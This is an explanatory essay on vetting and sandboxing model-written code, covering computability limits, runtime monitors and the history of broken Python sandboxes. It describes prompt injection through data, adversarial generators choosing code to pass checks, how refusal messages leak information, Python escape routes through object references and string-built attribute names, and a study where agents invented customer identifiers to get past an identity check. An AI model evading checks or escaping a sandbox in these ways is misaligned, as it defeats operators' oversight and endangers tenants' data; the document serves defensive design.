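# Static checking and runtime sandboxing of model-generated code: why some languages can be vetted before execution and others cannot

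## What is being checked, and against whom?

Static checking and sandboxing both limit what a program can do to the system that runs it. A static check examines the program's text before it runs, and accepts or rejects it. A sandbox lets the program run but limits what it can affect. Both are older than language models. In *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms*, Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider had in mind web browsers that download small programs and operating systems that load drivers for new devices. Language models now write such code too. When an assistant answers a question by writing a program, the software around it often runs that program immediately, before any human reads it. The generator is the model that writes the code. The host is the machine, process or database that runs the code and holds whatever needs protecting.

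### One question, two programs

Suppose a company sells order-management software to many businesses, its tenants, and keeps all their records in one database. In October 2026 an employee of tenant 7 asks the built-in assistant which customers ordered more than 1,000 euros' worth of goods last month. The generator could answer with a query in SQL, the standard language for putting questions to a database:

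```sql
SELECT c.name
FROM customers AS c
JOIN orders AS o ON o.customer_id = c.id
WHERE c.tenant_id = 7 AND o.tenant_id = 7
  AND o.ordered_at >= '2026-09-01'
  AND o.ordered_at <  '2026-10-01'
GROUP BY c.id, c.name
HAVING SUM(o.amount_eur) > 1000;
```

Or it could write ten lines of Python, a general-purpose programming language:

```python
import sqlite3
import pandas as pd
db = sqlite3.connect("sales.db")
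c = pd.read_sql("SELECT id, name FROM customers WHERE tenant_id = 7", db)
o = pd.read_sql("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE tenant_id = 7", db)
o = o[o["ordered_at"].str.startswith("2026-09")]
totals = o.groupby("customer_id")["amount_eur"].sum()
big = totals[totals > 1000]
names = c[c["id"].isin(big.index)]["name"]
print(names.to_list())
```

Both produce the same names, and both are subject to the same policy, which sets what generated code may read, change and contact. The code may read only tenant 7's rows in the tables `customers` and `orders`. It may not write anything or contact any other machine or program.

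Hamlen and colleagues define this kind of rule precisely. Let B be the set of forbidden events: a read from a third table, a read of another tenant's row, a write, or an outgoing connection. Let X be the set of all executions that a program could produce, on any input. The program satisfies the policy exactly when no execution in X contains an event from B. Most of the difficulty comes from having to cover all executions. A script that opens an outside connection only on the first of each month violates the policy no matter what day it runs.

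The policy does not ask for a right answer. A query that adds up August's orders obeys every clause of it.

### Reading the text or fencing the run

A static check, as Hamlen and colleagues define it, reaches its verdict strictly before the program runs. Accepted programs then run unhindered and rejected ones do not run at all. The work usually starts with a parser, which turns the text into a parse tree with one node for each construct. For the query, the tree looks roughly like this:

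```
SELECT
  output      c.name
  tables      customers AS c, orders AS o
  match       o.customer_id = c.id
  conditions  c.tenant_id = 7 AND o.tenant_id = 7 AND (two date limits)
  group by    c.id, c.name
  having      SUM(o.amount_eur) > 1000
```

A checker can walk through this tree, compare each node with an allowlist of permitted items, and refuse everything else. Here the allowlist might contain one kind of statement (`SELECT`), two tables and one function (`SUM`), and the checker might also require each table to have its own `tenant_id = 7` condition. A denylist names the forbidden items and permits the rest. If someone later adds a `salaries` table to the database, the allowlist already excludes it, but the denylist permits it until someone updates the list.

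A checker is sound if it never accepts code that breaks the policy. In practice, it will also reject some code that obeys the policy. The check just described would reject a harmless query with the condition `tenant_id = 3 + 4`. Livshits, Sridharan and colleagues (2015), in *In Defense of Soundiness*, describe the same trade-off for program analysis in general, because a sound analysis has to model every possible execution and stays manageable only by also allowing for behaviour that never occurs. A checker that rejects everything is sound, so the hard part is accepting useful programs without losing soundness.

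The Python script is much harder to check. Its third line parses as a call to something named `connect`, inside something named `sqlite3`, with a string as its argument. Whether the line obeys the policy depends on what those names refer to when it runs and on what the function does. The tenant conditions are inside quotation marks, so a Python parser treats them as plain text. No checker can settle such questions correctly for every program, as the next section explains.

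Most of the tools sold as static analysers do not try to be sound. Livshits and colleagues knew of no realistic whole-program tool without deliberate shortcuts, such as assuming that `eval`, which runs text as code, does nothing. Programmers who want help finding bugs can accept such shortcuts, but they are a more serious problem when the tool decides whether code may run on a host. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) reports that analysers flagged about 5% of the programs in one benchmark of insecure model-written code. They still missed between 6% and 20% in a second benchmark, which was assembled from the analysers' own warnings.

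A sandbox protects the host during the run that actually happens. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* studies mechanisms of this kind, which watch a program's steps and stop it when the next step would break the policy. Such a mechanism can use only the steps taken so far and has no information about other runs the program might have made. A sound static check covers every possible run, including runs on data that nobody has yet entered, so it refuses the first-of-the-month script outright. A sandbox without network access runs the script for weeks and blocks the connection when the script tries to make it. The host is safe either way, but the sandbox doesn't require anyone to work out what the script does, which is its great advantage with Python.

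An operating-system sandbox also cannot enforce the tenant clause on its own. Schneider observes that the vocabulary of an operating system (files, processes, connections) is a coarse basis for stating the minimum access a task needs. The sandbox can grant or refuse access to the file `sales.db`, but not to individual rows within it. The host must therefore either put only tenant 7's rows into the sandbox or leave the row filtering to a database outside it.

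No monitor that checks one run at a time can exactly enforce another kind of rule, which Schneider calls information flow. If the policy said that tenant 7 must learn nothing about tenant 8, checking it would require comparing runs with different tenant 8 data to see whether the output changes. The four clauses of the running policy avoid this problem because each forbids a recognisable event.

A designer can use both approaches. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a pipeline that parses generated code, checks the resulting tree against about 50 to 100 rules, can ask a human for approval, and then runs the code in a container. The pipeline adds 0.3 to 0.8 seconds on a cold start, so delay is a weak reason to omit either layer.

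Line 3 of the script also shows where a program's power comes from, since the file it names opens because the process has permission to open it. Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, call this ambient authority, meaning power that code exercises without having selected it. They compare it to a world with doors but no keys, where a door simply opens for the right person. The script also gets more power than it needs, because `sqlite3.connect` by default opens a file for writing as well as reading. *Knowledge boundary probing and demand-guided intervention for LLM-based power system code generation* (2026) makes the general point that running generated Python gives it the privileges of the environment it runs in.

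The alternative is a capability, a value that grants one specific power to any code that holds it. The host could open a read-only database connection restricted to tenant 7's rows in the two tables, and pass it to the script in place of line 3. If the script had no other route to the outside, the policy would be a list of what the host had passed to it. Ordinary Python can't guarantee that there is no other route, because the script can import another module and regain ambient authority.

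Each of these guarantees depends on a trusted base, which is all the software that must be correct for the guarantee to hold. The model that generates the code should never be part of it. For the query, the trusted base is the parser, the checker and the database, and the database must interpret the query the same way the parser does. For the sandboxed script, it is whatever software enforces the boundary, usually including the operating system's kernel.

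### Three kinds of generator

The value of a check depends on who wrote the code. The mildest case is a generator that makes mistakes, such as omitting the tenant condition in line 5, so that the code reads everybody's orders. *A Multimodal Conversational Agent for Tabular Data Analysis* (2025), which describes an assistant much like the one in the example, describes the risk that generated code will accidentally overwrite files, exhaust memory or leak private data. These mistakes are not designed to evade a check. If a checker catches 95% of them, and the rest are no more harmful than average, it removes about 95% of the damage.

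A prompt injection changes that. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for instructions that a third party plants in the data a model processes. In the running example, one of tenant 7's customers could type an instruction into a delivery note. When the generator reads a few rows to learn how the table looks, it follows that instruction and writes code that does what the customer wants. The employee who asked the question has done nothing wrong and sees nothing odd. NVIDIA's *How Code Execution Drives Key Risks in Agentic AI Systems* concludes that if the model follows untrusted input, its code is untrusted as well.

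The generator may also be adversarial because it has its own aims that the policy obstructs. Screening its inputs for injected instructions does not help in that case. An outsider who uses injection must first steer the model and then get the resulting code past the check. A model with its own aims only has to get past the check, and it may have information about how the check works. The term "adversarial generator" covers both kinds of model, because in each case the outsider or the model has chosen the code for its ability to pass the check.

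*Programming Satan's Computer*, by Anderson and Needham, makes the same distinction in cryptography. Engineers ordinarily assume a decent computer and a faulty program, and call this Murphy's computer. A computer controlled by an opponent gives wrong answers at the worst possible moment. The paper examines protocols of two to five messages, which one would expect to be short enough to get right. Yet a disastrous flaw in one published protocol went unnoticed for twelve years, and a flaw in another went unnoticed for seventeen. Ten lines of Python can also contain flaws that go unnoticed, despite being so short.

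A checker's accuracy on ordinary code is therefore a poor guide to how well it will stop an adversarial generator. Accuracy measures how often the checker is right on a collection of programs that nobody chose to fool it. An adversary looks for programs the checker gets wrong, and it needs only one. A checker that is right 99.9% of the time may be as easy to get past as one that is right 90% of the time, if each has a gap the adversary can find.

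The best measurements of this effect come from defences that protect models against hostile text, rather than from code checkers. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve such defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The gap can be smaller. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found that average success rose from 21.7% to 41.8% on one small model. I see no reason why code checkers tested only on fixed examples would avoid this problem, though their performance may drop by a different amount.

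One result in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), however, supports putting checks outside the generator. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, while a filter in ordinary application code let nothing through in 15,000 attacks. But the filter only had to keep a few planted secrets out of the model's replies, which is much easier than recognising a harmful program.

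### The arithmetic of retries

An adversarial generator can also try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If a check stops 99.9% of attempts, p is 0.1%, and the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. That chance reaches 50% at 693 attempts and 95% at about 3,000. To keep the risk over 1,000 attempts below 1%, the check could let through no more than about one attempt in 100,000. With a sound checker and a correct trusted base, p is zero, so further attempts don't increase the risk.

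Real attempts are not independent, so the chance that at least one succeeds can be higher or lower than independence would predict. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates for strong injections against one model of 4.7% on a single attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. If attempts were independent, the last two rates would be about 38% and 99%. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes lower rates for a newer model, 0.2% on one attempt and 2.0% within fifteen, where independence would give about 3%. The rates probably fall short because the average mixes easy targets with hard ones, and repeated attempts on a hard target mostly fail. A code checker with fixed rules is an extreme case, since it always returns the same verdict for the same text and only a changed program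 counts as a new attempt.

Assistants commonly return error messages to the generator so that it can repair its code, and the sandbox in *A Multimodal Conversational Agent for Tabular Data Analysis* reports errors explicitly. These messages help a generator that has misspelt a column name, but they also give an adversarial one information about the check. If a program breaks five rules and each refusal names one of them, the author can fix them one at a time; after a refusal without a reason, it has to guess which part was rejected. Anderson and Needham warned protocol designers against letting an opponent use them as an oracle, a source of answers to questions of the opponent's choosing. A host can follow that advice by refusing code without giving reasons and capping the number of attempts, but honest generators then lose the messages they need to correct their mistakes.

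## Why can no checker decide what an arbitrary program will do?

An ideal checker for the order-management assistant would accept every script that obeys the policy, refuse every script that breaks it, and always finish. No such checker can exist for a language like Python, however fast the host is. Proving this requires only one case of the policy's clause against writing, the rule that the program must never delete the table `orders`.

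### From halting to deleting a table

The proof rests on a result that Turing published in 1936 about a simpler question, whether a given program ever finishes or runs forever. This is the halting problem. Suppose someone had written a function `halts` that takes the text of any program, with its input already filled in, and always returns the right answer. The same person could then write the following program, where `my_text` holds the program's own text. (A standard technique lets a program reconstruct its own text.)

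```python
if halts(my_text):
    while True:
        pass
```

This program loops forever if `halts` returns True and finishes at once if it returns False. Either answer is wrong, so no such function exists.

Now suppose that a function `never_deletes` takes the text of any program and returns True exactly when no run of that program deletes the table. Take any program P that only computes and has no access to the database. Halting is just as undecidable for programs of this kind, since the argument above used nothing but computation. From P, build a new program Q:

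```python
run(P)
db.execute("DROP TABLE orders")
```

If P finishes, Q moves on to its second line and deletes the table. If P runs forever, Q never gets there and the table survives. So `never_deletes` returns True for Q exactly when P runs forever. Anyone who had the function could solve the halting problem for P by adding one line to it and running the checker. Nobody can solve the halting problem, so `never_deletes` cannot exist either. (P must have no database access because otherwise it might delete the table itself and then run forever, and the answer about Q would reveal nothing about halting.)

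The second line could just as well open a network connection or read tenant 8's rows. Hamlen and colleagues give the general result that guaranteeing a program will never produce a prohibited event is equivalent to solving the halting problem.

A particular P shows how hard the question can get:

```python
n = 4
while is_sum_of_two_primes(n):
    n += 2
db.execute("DROP TABLE orders")
```

The loop goes through the even numbers and stops at the first one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach conjectured in 1742 that there is no such number, and mathematicians worked on the question for centuries. A checker that was always right would have to settle it from these four lines, and would also have to settle every other conjecture that can be written as a search for a counterexample.

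Checking a program on a real computer is possible in principle but impractical. Because memory is finite, a checker could follow the program until it either stops or returns to an earlier state, but a single kilobyte has 2^8192 possible states, a number with 2,467 digits. A time limit, such as killing every script after ten seconds, also makes the question decidable without making the check practical. Hamlen and colleagues point out that "finishes within 100 steps" is a decidable property, because a program can read at most 100 input symbols in 100 steps and a checker can try every input of that length. Even with only two symbols, there are 2^100 such inputs, or about 10^30.

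### What Rice's theorem covers

People often cite Rice's theorem here. It concerns recursively enumerable sets of numbers, which are sets whose members some program can list. Many different programs may list the same set. If all programs are numbered, the index set of a class A of such sets consists of the numbers of all programs whose set belongs to A. As Sakharov states the theorem in the encyclopedia MathWorld, if the index set is recursive, meaning that an algorithm can decide membership in it, then A is either empty or contains every recursively enumerable set. Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, put it as "no nontrivial class is completely recursive". For example, no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program lists any number at all, or whether it lists only finitely many.

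The theorem is about what a program computes, but a policy on actions restricts what the program does while it runs. A 1986 note, *Rice's Theorem*, states the theorem for the input-output relation of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a program. Two scripts can print the same list of customers even though one deletes `orders` first. They have the same input-output relation, so no property of that relation distinguishes them.

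Rice's theorem does not cover every property of programs, because some are easy to decide. For example, a checker can determine whether a program's text contains the word `DROP`. A policy on actions therefore needs the direct reduction from the halting problem. Rice's theorem would apply if we counted every action as part of the output, but building Q takes only two lines and shows where the difficulty comes from.

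Security researchers reached the same limit early, when Cohen (1987) argued in *Computer Viruses* that defence against viruses is infeasible in large classes of systems. *Cure of Computer Viruses* sets out the central argument in a few lines of code. It starts with a supposedly perfect detector D and a program that runs D on itself, then infects other programs only if D clears it. D is wrong either way, because the program infects nothing if D classifies it as a virus and spreads if D clears it.

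### Refusing harmless programs

D's mistake is harmful only when it fails to flag a virus. When it wrongly classifies the program as a virus, the host just loses a program it didn't need. Evans (2017), in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, writes that "impossible doesn't mean hopeless", and that the way forward is to redefine the problem.

No checker can always finish, never accept a bad program and never refuse a good one, but a checker can meet any two of these demands. If it must always finish, it can avoid accepting bad programs by refusing everything, or avoid refusing good ones by accepting everything. If it may run forever, it can avoid both errors. Hamlen and colleagues describe a procedure that tries longer and longer runs of a program on every possible input and halts when it finds a violation. It eventually catches every bad program, but on a harmless one it searches forever.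 Software testing likewise can find a violation but cannot establish that there is none.

A sound checker that has to finish therefore rejects some harmless programs. Such checkers usually work by over-approximation. As before, let X be the set of all executions a program could produce and B the set of forbidden events. The checker computes a set X′ that contains all of X and possibly some executions that can never happen. It accepts the program only if no execution in X′ contains an event from B, which guarantees that no execution in X does either. Otherwise it rejects the program, even though the forbidden event may appear only in executions that can never happen.

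This small program is harmless:

```python
n = len(rows)
if n * (n + 1) % 2 == 1:
    db.execute("DROP TABLE orders")
print(n)
```

One of any two consecutive whole numbers is even, so their product is even and the condition is never true. The program therefore only prints the number of rows. But a simple checker ignores conditions and treats both branches of an `if` as possible. Its X′ contains two kinds of execution, one that prints and one that deletes the table and then prints. Deleting the table is forbidden, so the checker rejects the program.

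A better checker could track whether each value is odd or even. It would find that the product is even in both cases, drop the impossible branch from X′ and accept. But it would refuse again if the condition were `n * (n + 1) * (n + 2) % 3 != 0`, which is also never true, because whether a number is odd or even doesn't determine whether it is divisible by three. The designer can add tracking of remainders after division by three, but the reduction guarantees that no finite series of such improvements will cover every harmless program.

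The company loses nothing when the checker refuses this program. No employee's question requires a report with a table deletion in a dead branch, and a non-malicious generator can rewrite the report without one. The undecidable cases in the proof are mostly programs that nobody wants. The practical concern is how much useful code a sound checker must refuse, which depends on how clearly the language shows where a program uses powers such as deleting a table.

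The line `handlers[kind](row)` looks up a function in a table and calls it, and the value of `kind` comes from the data. Unless the checker can work out what the table holds, X′ has to include calls to any function the process can reach, including one that deletes `orders`. A sound checker must then refuse the line, even though such code is common. In a language where every write starts with a dedicated keyword and nothing else can write, the checker can look for those keywords while wrongly rejecting almost no useful programs. Some questions about queries are also undecidable, such as whether two queries always return the same rows, but enforcing a policy on reads and writes doesn't require answering them.

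### Stopping a program just in time

A runtime monitor only has to decide whether the next command is forbidden, which is easier than predicting whether P will finish. Suppose the host runs Q under a monitor that checks each database command before it takes effect. If P finishes, the next command is the deletion, and the monitor stops the program. If P never finishes, Q never reaches the deletion and the table is safe.

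Hamlen and colleagues compare static checks with runtime monitors. The policies that a static check can enforce exactly are the decidable ones. A monitor can enforce these too, by running the static check when the program loads, except where its own intervention would break the policy. A monitor can also exactly enforce some policies that a static check can only approximate. Their example is a policy that forbids writes to the first 512 cells of storage, which stand for the boot sector of a disk.

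Schneider had earlier shown that monitors can enforce only safety properties, which are policies whose violation happens at a definite point in a run and can't be undone later. These policies can depend on what the program has already done. In his example, a program may send messages only until it reads a file. The monitor just has to remember whether a read has happened and, if so, stop the program when it first tries to send. A static check for the same policy would have to determine whether any run performs a read and later a send, which is equivalent to the halting problem.

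Schneider warns that the monitor in this example enforces the informal rule only if its "send" event covers every way of sending a message, some of which may be deep inside the system. An adversarial generator would look for a route the monitor's designer forgot. The guarantee also fails if the program can alter the monitor's memory, so the two must be isolated from each other.

Monitors can't enforce some other policies at all. "The script eventually prints an answer" is not a safety property, because any unfinished run might still print one, so the rule is never broken at any point in the run. "The script answers within ten seconds" can be broken at a specific point, but stopping the script doesn't make it answer. Schneider makes the same observation about waiting times for a shared resource, since a monitor can halt a program but can't stop time from passing.

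Sometimes a monitor can detect a violation only when it is too late to prevent it. Hamlen and colleagues use this problem to correct Schneider's account. In their example, a program declares that it has finished with a shared resource, and a service then gives the resource to someone else. If the first program uses the resource again, the monitor can detect that use but not block it. To act in time, the monitor would have had to determine, when the program made its declaration, whether it would ever use the resource again, which is also equivalent to the halting problem.

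Even when a monitor can intervene, it may do so after the program has done part of its work. Suppose a generated script is allowed to email invoices, and it has sent 400 of 1,000 when it attempts something forbidden. The monitor prevents the forbidden act, but only 400 customers have their invoices. Hamlen and colleagues note that a monitor may have to roll back a partly completed computation, which a static check never has to do.

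### Policies that compare runs

Information-flow rules such as secrecy reverse the advantage. Suppose tenant 7's scripts may read tenant 8's sales total for some internal purpose but must reveal nothing about it. Here are two programs, the first of which is harmless:

```python
# Program A
if total_8 > 1_000_000:
    pass
print(0)
```

```python
# Program B
if total_8 > 1_000_000:
    print(1)
else:
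    print(0)
```

When the total is 400,000, both programs read it, compare it with a million and print 0. A monitor that observes only these identical steps must either allow both programs or stop both. If it allows both, tenant 7 learns from B that the total is at most a million, but stopping both would block a program that reveals nothing. B's leak shows up only when this run is compared with another. A policy against such leaks therefore applies to the whole set of runs, and Clarkson and Schneider later called such policies hyperproperties.

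A monitor can still enforce a stricter policy, such as forbidding any read of `total_8`. That prevents the leak but also rules out program A. Schneider observes that monitors said to prevent information flow actually enforce a stronger policy of this kind.

A static check can examine both branches. A type system for secrecy can mark `total_8` as secret and reject any `print` whose execution depends on a secret condition, so it accepts A and rejects B. It also rejects a program that prints 0 in both branches, even though this reveals nothing. The type system is therefore conservative too, but it allows some useful computation on secret data that a ban on reading would rule out.

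Hamlen and colleagues also consider a third method, rewriting a program before running it. In their example, a directory contains a file whose existence is secret, and the policy requires an untrusted program to behave as it would if the file were not there. A monitor cannot enforce this, even by running two copies of the program at once, one with the file and one without. One run can lag behind the other and still reach the same result, so the monitor might have to wait indefinitely before it could determine that they differ. A rewriter can change the program so that every listing of the directory omits the file. Programs that would have ignored the file behave as before, and the others can no longer react to it, so the rewriter doesn't need to determine which kind of program it is changing.

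A database connection restricted to tenant 7's rows has the same effect without any change to the script.

The table below lists four of the policies that Hamlen and colleagues classify. "Yes" means that the method can prevent every violation without changing how compliant programs behave.

| Policy | Static check | Monitor | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finishes within 100 steps | Yes | Yes | Yes |
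| Never writes to the boot sector | No | Yes | Yes |
| Behaves as if the secret file did not exist | No | No | Yes |
| Finishes on at least one input | No | No | No |

A static check can still prevent violations in the rows marked "No", provided that it may refuse some obedient programs as well.

### The trade-off in systems built on language models

In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) looked for this trade-off in 38 studies of agents, language models that carry out a task through a series of actions such as database calls. Fifteen of the studies describe static methods, which check an agent's plan before it runs, and eight describe monitors, which check it during the run. The survey found that static methods can give guarantees over every run but need the whole plan in advance, while monitors can handle plans that develop during the run but guarantee only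 one step or a few.

AgentProof, one of the static tools in the survey, analyses graphs of an agent's possible steps. It takes less than a second for graphs of up to 5,000 nodes, and it found structural defects in 27% of 18 workflows. Most deployed agents have no such graph because they choose each action after seeing the result of the last one, so Dantas and colleagues recommend monitoring these agents.

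That advice applies only partly to generated code. A script is complete before it runs, so a static checker can examine all of it, and the obstacle is the one in the halting proof. The survey's point applies again when an agent writes a second script after reading the output of the first. The host can check each script separately, but enforcing a rule such as "no sending after reading" then requires a monitor that records what earlier scripts did.

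The survey also concludes that no existing method combines soundness, completeness (refusing nothing harmless), scalability and two other properties. For arbitrary programs, the halting proof already showed that no static check that always finishes can be both sound and complete. Monitors do better in theory, since they can stop every forbidden event they recognise. The survey reports that a monitor called AgentSpec prevented more than 90% of unsafe executions by code-writing agents, with an overhead of milliseconds per rule. It compares six enforcement systems on overhead, but five of them have no reported figure.

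All of these methods depend on a correct policy. Dantas and colleagues report a benchmark in which GPT-4o, a 2024 model, translated descriptions of planning problems into a formal language. Its output was valid in form 96.1% of the time but had the right meaning 24.8% of the time; the best specially trained model reached 34.2%. If a host lets a model write the policy as well as the code, a sound checker could enforce the wrong rule. The four clauses of the order-management policy are short enough for a person to write and review.

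One study in the survey tested a monitor with two open-weight models as agents in simulated customer-service tasks. The monitor blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. When the monitor blocked one route, the agents made up customer identifiers to get past the identity check, and when it blocked those, they made up others. The low completion rate is consistent with Schneider's theory, under which a program that a monitor has stopped obeys the policy whether or not it has done its job. Nobody has replicated the study, and the survey gives its figures the lowest rating for certainty.

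Blocking actions does not always reduce the share of tasks completed. Agent-C, another system in the survey, steers the model towards a permitted action when it is about to choose one that would break a rule. With GPT-5, compliance rose from 83.7% to 100%, and task completion rose from 66.1% to 70.6%. The tests covered only retail and airline tasks, where the designers could list the permitted actions in advance.

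## Why do filters on Python and shell code fail?

A sound checker for Python must reject every line whose effect it cannot determine, which would rule out a good deal of ordinary code. Most tools that screen generated Python are filters instead. They search the text for constructs known to be dangerous, such as opening a file or starting another program, and let everything else run. A filter works only if the dangerous operation appears in the text in a recognisable form, but a Python script can carry out an operation without naming it.

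### A name that never appears in the text

Suppose the order records give each order's value in several currencies, and each employee's settings say which one to use. The assistant could write:

```python
field = "amount_" + settings["currency"]
total = sum(getattr(order, field) for order in orders)
```

The built-in function `getattr` looks up an attribute, a named part of an object, and takes the name as a string. For an employee in Berlin, the string is `amount_eur`, and the second line of this harmless and useful script adds up the euro amounts.

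Now suppose each order also has an attribute `internal_margin` that the assistant must not read. If a script contains `order.internal_margin`, the parse tree has a node with that name, and the filter can reject the script. In the currency script, the call to `getattr` contains only the variable `field`, whose value depends on settings the filter doesn't have. The filter can either accept the line without determining which attribute it reads, or ban `getattr` and block the currency report.

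A better filter could join strings that appear in the script, so it would recognize `"amount_" + "eur"` as `"amount_eur"`. But a script can use any computation to build a string, and the halting argument rules out an analysis that can determine the result in every case.

Banning `getattr` is also not enough. Python's `str.format` method can look up attributes named in a string without calling `getattr`, and `eval` and `exec` run a string as code. The filter needs a separate ban for each, but text formatting is common in scripts that print a report.

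The host can instead postpone the check until runtime. If it replaces `getattr` with its own version, that version receives the complete name and can compare it with an allowlist. This part of the filter becomes a runtime monitor and has the weakness Schneider described, since it covers only the lookups that pass through it.

### Objects that lead to other objects

A host might try to restrict the names a script starts with. Python looks up names in a namespace, a table of the names available to a piece of code, and the host can supply one that is almost empty. If the table has no entry for `open`, the script can't use that name to open a file.

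*The Glass Sandbox*, by the security company Checkmarx, explains why an empty table of names is not enough. Every Python value refers to its class, every class refers to the class it inherits from, and all classes descend from one common ancestor. From that ancestor, a script can list the other classes in the process, including one that loads modules. Checkmarx demonstrated this on `pandas.eval`, a function in a popular data-analysis library that evaluates text as an expression. The test gave the function only two named numbers and the library itself. An expression that used none of these names still ran an operating system command by starting from an empty value and following the references from there. The library's maintainers replied that they had never designed the function as a safe sandbox for untrusted input.

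In ordinary Python, a script can therefore use even a string to indirectly reach most of what the process can do, so the host can't confine the script to a few capabilities by choosing which values to pass to it.

Code can also get around a filter through the libraries it is allowed to import. A script that calculates monthly totals needs pandas, and pandas loads other modules that read files and interact with the operating system. The script can often reach those modules as attributes of pandas. Allowing one library may therefore also allow everything it has imported, which whoever wrote the allowlist probably never reviewed.

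### From rexec to pysandbox

Python used to come with a sandbox. The `rexec` module ran code in a restricted environment, and its companion `Bastion` limited access to an object's attributes. Guido van Rossum, Python's creator, disabled both in January 2003. In *Deleting rexec.py and Bastion.py* (2003), he reported serious security problems starting with Python 2.2 and said that the developers lacked the resources to fix them. The release notes for Python 2.3 attribute the problems to new-style classes, a redesign of the object system that opened new ways out of the restricted environment. A change to the language can thus break a filter that nobody has modified. Staying on an older version of Python didn't help, since `rexec` had known bugs there too.

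Victor Stinner made the next serious attempt, pysandbox, which he released in June 2010. It lasted three years. In *The pysandbox project is broken* (2013), Stinner says he took over an idea from a developer called Tav, whose own sandbox other developers had quickly broken. According to Nick Coghlan (2013), in a reply with the same title, Stinner wanted to prove wrong the colleagues who had told him that a replacement for `rexec` wouldn't work.

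*Python jails*, a 2011 discussion on the Python developers' mailing list, describes the sandbox's design. Untrusted code ran in a new, empty namespace and received outside objects through read-only stand-ins. An allowlist controlled which modules it could import. The sandbox also used a denylist to hide certain attributes that lead from one object to another.

Over the next three years people kept finding ways out, and Stinner kept adding restrictions. Each restriction also affected harmless scripts:

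| Problem | Stinner's response | Cost to harmless scripts |
|---|---|---|
| A script could alter the table of built-in functions | Block operations that change dictionaries | They could no longer delete a dictionary entry |
| An error message could quote a line from any file | Block `compile()` by default | They could no longer compile text into code |
| An error record led to the host's own variables | Hide the attributes along that path | Error reports worked badly, so debugging was harder |
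| A script could crash the interpreter and the host with it | Begin moving scripts to a separate process | The host had to convert every object it passed to them |

A public security challenge in 2013 found the second and third problems in less than a day. When Python finds a syntax error, it displays the offending line, so a function unrelated to files could print a file's contents even with `open` blocked. Stinner regarded this error message as proof that the design could not work. Nobody could be sure of having listed every function that accesses the disk as a side effect.

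Stinner concluded that pysandbox was "broken by design". Its trusted base was the whole core of Python, and just two directories of that core contained more than 126,000 lines of C. He also considered it unusable for anything more complex than evaluating `1+(2*3)`, because a secure sandbox needed all the restrictions at once. Several companies had asked him about running it in production. Christian Tismer wrote in another message headed *The pysandbox project is broken* (2013) that he had been about to do so until he noticed its flaws.

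### The 2016 challenge

Python programmers mark internal attributes with a leading underscore and trust one another to leave them alone. In *Challenge* (2016), Jon Ribbens proposed enforcing that convention with a static check. His program parsed a script before running it and rejected any name or attribute that began with an underscore. It also removed built-in functions such as `open`, banned a few other attribute names, and at first allowed no imports. Ribbens invited the Python developers to break the program and tell him whether the approach was sound.

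The first escape came after about an hour. Ribbens had allowed `exec`, and when a script called it with an extra argument, Python gave the code in the string the full set of built-in functions. Half an hour later, another developer used a new kind of object from Python 3.5, a version Ribbens had never used. These objects had an attribute that led to the currently running functions, and its name did not start with an underscore. Ribbens added the name to his list of bans, but Stinner, who had joined the discussion, noticed that he had misspelt it. Ribbens thought that other bans already blocked this route.

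Some problems involved objects that the script shared with the host. After Ribbens added an allowlist of about two dozen modules, Chris Angelico found that one of them, `decimal`, gave scripts access to a settings object that the host also used. In the order-management system, a script could use it to reduce the number of digits the host keeps when adding up invoices, making the invoices wrong without ever leaving the sandbox. Ribbens took the module off the list.

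Four days after the challenge began, Stinner wrote a file to the disk from inside the sandbox. He used a helper function in one of the permitted modules that copies attributes from one object to another. Ribbens had replaced `getattr` in the script's namespace with a restricted version, but the helper was library code and still used the original. The forbidden attribute name appeared in Stinner's script only inside a string, as `amount_` does in the currency script, so the parse-tree check did not detect it.

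The developers disagreed about what such failures prove. Ribbens called the first one a stupid bug that didn't show whether the method worked. Isaac Morland asked for a formal proof that the sandbox was unbreakable, and Ribbens answered that almost no software has one, not even the software that runs the internet. Maciej Fijalkowski argued that fixing whatever the mailing list found would not make the sandbox secure, because real attackers would spend more than five minutes on it.

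Python has no designed boundary between two pieces of code in the same process. An operating system does have one between programs, because a program must make a system call, a request to the kernel, to affect anything outside its own memory. Ribbens was right that operating systems have holes too and that people rely on unproved software every day, but he had to construct his boundary out of rules about names, and any feature of the language or its libraries could provide a way across it. David Wilson compared the project to securing Windows 3.1, which had no memory protection to build on. Ribbens named his program "unsafe" and warned people not to use it for any real purpose.

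### The C code underneath

The standard Python interpreter, CPython, is written largely in C, including its built-in types, so a filter on Python text never examines that code. Stinner counted 20,156 lines of C implementing the string type alone and asked Ribbens whether he had reviewed them all, since a single line that gave access to the host's namespace would defeat the sandbox.

Steven D'Aprano (2016), also in *Challenge*, thought this argument was too broad. A script can call string methods but not arbitrary lines of C, and someone could review one by one the 44 string methods whose names have no leading underscore. For instance, `isdigit` returns True or False whatever its underlying code does, so it can't give the script access to a namespace.

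D'Aprano's review would cover what the methods are supposed to do. It would presumably flag Stinner's example, the formatting method that looks up attributes, although Ribbens pointed out that formatting returns only text about an object and gives the script no access to the object itself. The review would not cover bugs, as D'Aprano acknowledged. A mistake in C code can let a caller overwrite memory and so run instructions of its choosing. All 20,156 lines therefore remain in the trusted base, even if a reviewer approves every method.

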